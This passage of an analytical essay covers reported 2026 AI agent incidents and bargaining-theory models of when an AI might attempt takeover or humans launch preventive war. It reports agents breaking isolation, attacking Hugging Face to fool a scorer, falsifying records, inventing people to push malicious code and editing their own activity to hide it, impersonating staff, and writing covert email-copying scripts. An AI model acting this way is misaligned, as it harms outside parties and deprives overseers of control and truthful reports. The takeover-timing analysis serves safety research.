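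Even an unmistakable failed attempt may be little evidence of how an AI that is sure to win would behave. Another participant accepted that an AI with a 10% chance of winning might gamble because it expected stronger rivals later. But they thought an AI with a 95% chance would be in a substantially different situation, because it would actually have an incentive to attack. The formula supports this, since fear of failure can restrain an AI with a 10% chance that has no other reason to hold back, but would restrain one with a 95% chance much less.

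As noted in the Barak discussion, the AIs that people catch early will mostly be the reckless ones, and fixing those might do nothing about AIs that wait.

Still, the reply can go too far. A failed takeover would leave people knowing much more than they do now about an AI that was sure to win, though less than they needed to. It would prove that ordinary training can produce an AI that wants to take over, which Barnett and his co-authors consider implausible on present evidence. It would also expose security holes that a stronger AI might have used.

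### What AI agents did in 2026

No known AI has tried to take over the world, but in 2026 several attacked outside organisations without anyone telling them to. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises. About a third of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

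The agents seem to have done it mainly to pass the exercises. They had already found a way to work out the answers, but believed the automatic scorer would reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the agents could have passed by just submitting theirs.

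Carlsmith's conditions help explain why these agents did not wait. An agent whose goal is to pass an exercise this week has little to gain from waiting until next year. The misconduct is therefore better evidence about AIs with short-term goals than about AIs with the lasting goals that a patient takeover would require.

But METR reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent that accepts failure so that others can succeed may be hard to deter with the threat of shutdown.

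The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title as the report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, was more alarmed. She had also worked on the investigation, but was writing in a personal capacity. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She was not sure people would get another warning as clear, because later groups of agents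 could cover their tracks better.

Her 50% is a subjective estimate. It is most convincing about scale, cooperation and concealment, all of which would help in a takeover. It is less convincing about motive, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody has shown that they sought power for any other purpose. One commenter on her post suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete the task. Even so, that behavior could be dangerous if a future task were easier to complete with control of the company's computers.

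METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests, also in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models with open access to the internet attempted hacking exercises in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

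In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI was not certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the people were fictional, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat real people.

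### Later incidents

Most incidents that companies and news outlets have reported since then also involve agents trying too hard to finish a task. In September, Anthropic reviewed four cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic searched for other cases and found none as severe.

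AI agents in one test acted conspicuously instead of waiting for a better moment. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in October, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's website for passwords during a test by a company called Trajectory Labs. The testers had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and set up a hotline where the agents could write to humans. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours, posing as Epoch employees in some of them. Trajectory Labs said that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

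An incident that OpenAI disclosed in November is harder to explain as excessive effort. After its context (the working memory it uses to track a task) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read, but was not certain.

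These cases are evidence against the idea that AIs with unwanted aims will all behave perfectly until they can win. Agents broke rules when they had a good chance of getting caught, and people caught them, much as Barak expected. The warnings also reached the US Senate, where METR's president testified at a hearing on rogue AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

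But the cases cannot show how likely success would have to be before an AI tried to take over, because none of these agents is known to have considered a takeover. They also cannot show how many AIs are waiting, because an AI that waits successfully causes no incident.

### Good behaviour that is hard to interpret

Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why the newer ones improved. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were being tested. Either would produce the same test results, but only better training would make the models safer outside a test.

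Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so especially often in the scenarios most relevant here, those about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision.

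A model's private reasoning may also differ from its visible behaviour. AISI placed models partway through work in which they appeared to have already been reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible behaviour, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI does not know why. This shows that a model can present sabotage as harmless work, though AISI had set up the situation and the model had not started the sabotage itself.

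Other evidence about Mythos Preview suggests that a model can have an inhibition and still act against it. In one test, a user forgot to give an early version the tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. Anthropic's researchers detected activity inside the model that they associate with guilt, but the model went ahead anyway. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such behaviour came from trying to finish the user's task and not from a hidden goal.

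METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a misbehaving agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could test this by rerunning the agent many times from the same point while changing its chance of success, the penalty for failure or its prospects if it obeys the rules. An agent that cheated only when it was unlikely to get caught would be making some of the calculation behind a treacherous turn. The results would give a rough break-even point for small offences, which people can safely let the agent commit.

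## How people respond to a fast or a slow shift in power

An AI that is deciding when to attack has to guess what people will do in the meantime. People who expect an AI to overtake them could start a preventive war, trying to shut it down while they would probably still win. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish this from a pre-emptive war, which a side starts because it thinks the other is about to attack. Whether a preventive war makes sense for people depends on how fast power is shifting as well as how far.

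### Why there is usually a deal

Wars destroy things that both sides want. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational states should therefore nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. This is the bargaining model of war.

Suppose people and an AI both want the world's resources, a war would destroy 20% of them, and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each would get 40% on average by fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. A much stronger side still gains from a deal. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it would get 72% on average by fighting and people would get 8%, so both gain from any deal that leaves people with between 8% and 28%. Barnett's case for trade between people and AIs relies on the same reasoning.

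Wars happen anyway, partly because the two sides can disagree about who would win. If people and the AI each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each wants at least 56% of the resources, and together those demands exceed what there is to share.

The other reason is that a side may not trust its opponent to keep a deal. An AI that promises people half of everything may be able to take it all in five years, and no court could stop it. Even if the AI intends to keep its promise, a later model may be the one that has to, because developers replace their models far more often than countries replace their leaders. Patell and Guest raise the same problem for governments, whose leaders and aims change.

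### Fighting before it is too late

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when this lack of trust leads to war. A rising side can hand over everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then win by fighting. If the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than the two sides would save by avoiding war, no credible offer can satisfy the declining side, so it attacks.

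In a simple version, people have a chance *p* of winning a war this year and *p* − Δ next year. All the world's resources are worth 1 a year, the winner keeps them forever, and people value next year's resources at a fraction *δ* of this year's. A war costs people *c*, once. If the AI will later offer people only what they could then get by fighting, they do better to fight now when:

p + δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 + c(1 − δ)

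The 1 on the right is the most the AI can offer this year, which is everything. The term with Δ is what people lose by being weaker in every later year.

If *p* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, owning everything forever is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5. People fight if their chance of winning is about to fall by more than about four percentage points. The table shows what happens if that chance falls from 70% to 30% at different speeds.

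| Time the fall takes | Fall each year | Most people can get by waiting | Do they fight now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 points | 3.25 | yes |
| 5 years | 8 points | 6.13 | yes |
| 10 years | 4 points | 6.49 | yes, narrowly |
| 20 years | 2 points | 6.67 | no |

How people respond has a tipping point, even if AI power rises by degrees. People go to war if their power falls over ten years, but not if it falls by the same amount over eleven.

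The exact speed depends on the assumptions. If the AI would also lose 0.5 in a war, and it later let people keep everything both sides saved by avoiding war, people would accept a single fall of up to about 14 points. For a larger fall, a theorem in Baliga and Sjöström implies that no way of bargaining can guarantee permanent peace.

Patience matters even more. If people valued next year's resources at 99% of this year's, perhaps because they cared about their grandchildren, they would fight over the twenty-year fall too. Under the original assumptions about bargaining, the fall would have to take about 130 years for them to avoid a war.

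People also won't fight unless they expect their odds to fall. If they think there is only a 5% chance that their odds will drop by 40 points next year, the expected drop is two points and they don't fight. They would need to put the chance at about 10% before they fought. A takeoff that lasted a few days might therefore provoke no war, because it would be over before most people believed in it. Patell and Guest similarly argue that rival states need less reassurance if they doubt that the United States will ever get a decisive advantage.

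### Giving way a little each year

In the twenty-year case, the AI can keep the peace by making each year's deal as good for people as fighting. This means giving them 83% of all resources in the first year and 45% in the twentieth. Once people's odds of winning a war stop falling, the AI no longer has to compensate them for a further fall, so their share drops to 25% and stays there. That drop might well shock them, but by then they would have only a 30% chance of winning.

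A slow shift can therefore prevent a terrible war, but it can also mean that people never reach a point at which they would resist. In each of those twenty years, they would have expected fighting to leave them no better off. People could lose their influence in the same way under gradual disempowerment, and they would have no declared opponent to bargain with.

The things people give up may also make the AI stronger. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that helps its holder win a war. The weaker state gives way every time if each concession changes the odds only slightly, even though it knows that the first demand will lead to others. Baliga and Sjöström call this salami tactics, because the stronger side takes one slice at a time, each just small enough that it isn't worth a fight.

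The worse a war would be for people, the larger the slices the AI can take. Suppose people start with everything and their chance of winning always equals the share they still hold. With *δ* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.5 as before, the AI can take only half a percentage point a year, and people still have half of everything after a century. If a war would be as bad for people as losing all the world's resources for five years, the AI can take five points a year.

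After ten years people would have half of everything and an even chance of winning. That chance is worth five years of resources, but the war would take the same amount from them, so they would no longer have a reason to fight and the AI could take the rest. In this example people lose half of what they began with in a single year, even though power shifts smoothly and nobody starts a war.

Peace can break down if one concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war. In Powell's account, this happens when the next piece of territory includes a mountain pass or a river crossing. If both sides care enough about the future, even a small jump in those odds can cause a war.

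### Slow shifts that still cause wars

Krainin (2015) showed that a relatively slow shift in power can cause a preventive war if it goes on for long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay. A shift is therefore not always safe when each year's change is small, contrary to what the examples so far suggest.

The more generous version of the worked example, in which the AI lets people keep all the savings from peace, illustrates the first point. A single fall from 70% to 62% would not lead to war, because people could get up to about 7.0 by waiting and only 6.5 by fighting. But if four more falls of the same size were to follow, people would get only about 6.2 by waiting, even if the AI gave them everything for five years and then the best deal it could be trusted to keep. They would do better to fight at the start, although no single year's fall would have been worth a war.

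In the simplest case of a delayed attack, people expect their odds of winning to drop sharply, but not for some years. If they think their odds will hold for nine years and collapse in the tenth, they can accept good terms for nine years and then attack, so years of peace would not prove that they had accepted the AI's rise.

It is hard to tell how often real leaders reason like this. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it expected Russia to grow stronger. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains why statistics haven't settled the matter. The theory is about leaders' expectations of their rivals' future strength, but most data record only how strong the rivals were.

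### Goldstein on a war between people and AIs

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with people's goals. He thinks the usual reasons for peace would be especially weak between these AIs and people.

Humans and AIs may struggle to negotiate because they would probably disagree about who would win a war. There is no obvious way to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning, and nobody has fought such a war. Germs and poison gas may not affect an AI. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. Those people would put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

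He proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, and more research into how AI systems work internally. This should help prevent wars that start from overconfidence, but it could make a preventive war more likely if people learned from the tests that their odds of winning were about to collapse. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted.

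Goldstein's second problem is that AI power may grow quickly and in jumps. He cites research from 2022 in which language models suddenly became able to do tasks that smaller models could not do at all, and he expects AIs that improve themselves to speed up this growth further. Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily, but the odds of a war could still change suddenly.

He adds that people and AIs may have to bargain over power itself. An AI might want the right to improve itself, or want people to give up the switch that turns it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little would shift power a little. Fearon's later model suggests that peace is more achievable than this implies, because the weaker side can accept a series of small shifts, although it loses a little each time. The off switch is a harder case because people either can turn the AI off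 or they can't, so giving up the switch might shift power all at once.

The third problem is how bad a war would get once it started. Two enemies may both want to limit the war, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other probably will too.

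Human enemies have often kept wars limited by stopping at lines both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Goldstein thinks many of these would be missing in a war with AIs. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs, and the AIs' data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. He suggests creating new focal points, for instance by publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of AI computers, or by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. The danger of total war might also affect bargaining before a war, because people will give up more to avoid a war they expect to be worse.

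### Would a cap on AI progress help?

To prevent sudden power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AIs from improving other AIs. In the worked example, peace would hold if people's chance of winning fell by less than about four percentage points a year.

But how much a cap on AI's abilities limits its chance of winning depends on *m*, which measures how much an edge in strength matters in the contest formula used earlier. If *m* is 1 and people have a 70% chance of winning, the AI's strength relative to theirs can grow by nearly 20% in a year before their chance falls by four points. If *m* is 10, it can grow by only about 2%. Since nobody knows *m* for a war that has never happened, nobody could say in advance which cap was strict enough.

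A limit on speed also doesn't change where the shift ends. If people's odds fall from 70% to 30% over twenty years instead of one, they avoid the war but still end up with a quarter of the world's resources. To keep more than that, they would have to stop AI's relative power from rising past some level, which demands much more than slowing the rise.

Goldstein's other proposals aim to make peace more valuable to AIs. He suggests giving them property and contract rights so they can trade, and perhaps letting them take part in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight one another. But that record comes entirely from human countries, and it may depend on conditions AIs wouldn't share, such as having voters who would die in a war.

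### Who would be fighting whom?

All of this assumes that people and AIs are two parties that can each make a decision and stick to it, which may not be true of either. Goldstein answers this objection mainly for the AIs. He argues that they would not need a government to fight, because they could begin with strikes, pool their money online, and later fight a civil war inside a weak country. He points out that most modern wars are civil wars. A single powerful AI, or many copies of one, would fit the model even better.

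The objection is stronger when applied to humans, because someone has to start a preventive war. A country that bombs another country's data centres bears the burden of the attack alone, while everyone else shares the benefit.

Suppose people's chance of winning a war against an AI is about to fall from 70% to 30% in a single year, and a country with a tenth of the world's resources would have to bear the whole cost of the war. Fighting is worth 0.2 to that country and waiting is worth up to 0.325, so it waits. If all countries decided together, they would fight, because fighting would be worth twice as much to them as waiting. People might therefore fail to resist even when they can see a fast shift coming and would probably win if they fought.

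But division can also lead to war. Powell describes a case in which a country goes to war only because its own factions cannot trust each other to share what it has. A government that feared losing power at home to the owners of an AI might likewise attack the AI, even if a deal would be better for the country as a whole.

### When there is nothing left to bargain with

Another objection is that an AI with a decisive advantage would have no reason to bargain. Goldstein partly accepts this. He leaves out AIs far stronger than people because they would lose almost nothing in a war. He compares them to humans stepping on anthills.

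Even an AI that is certain to win a war may gain from a deal with people, because a war could destroy resources it would otherwise keep. The most people can get from such a deal is the share of the world's resources that the war would destroy. If that share is 20%, the AI gains from any deal that leaves people with less than 20%, but if it is only 1%, people can hope for 1% at most. They might get much less, since they would have nothing to gain by fighting and the AI would know it.

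The AI also has to be trustworthy for as long as the deal lasts. If it will soon be able to win a war without damage, it can offer people 15% today and take it back later. People could respond to that threat by fighting early when they had a 70% chance of winning, but not when they are certain to lose.

How much Goldstein's analysis applies therefore depends on how long AIs and people stay close enough in power for both sides to fear a war. He expects this middle range of power to be wide. If it lasted six years, as in the earlier example with *m* at 1, people would have time to negotiate and to see whether the first deals held. Eight months, as in the example with *m* at 10, would probably be too short.
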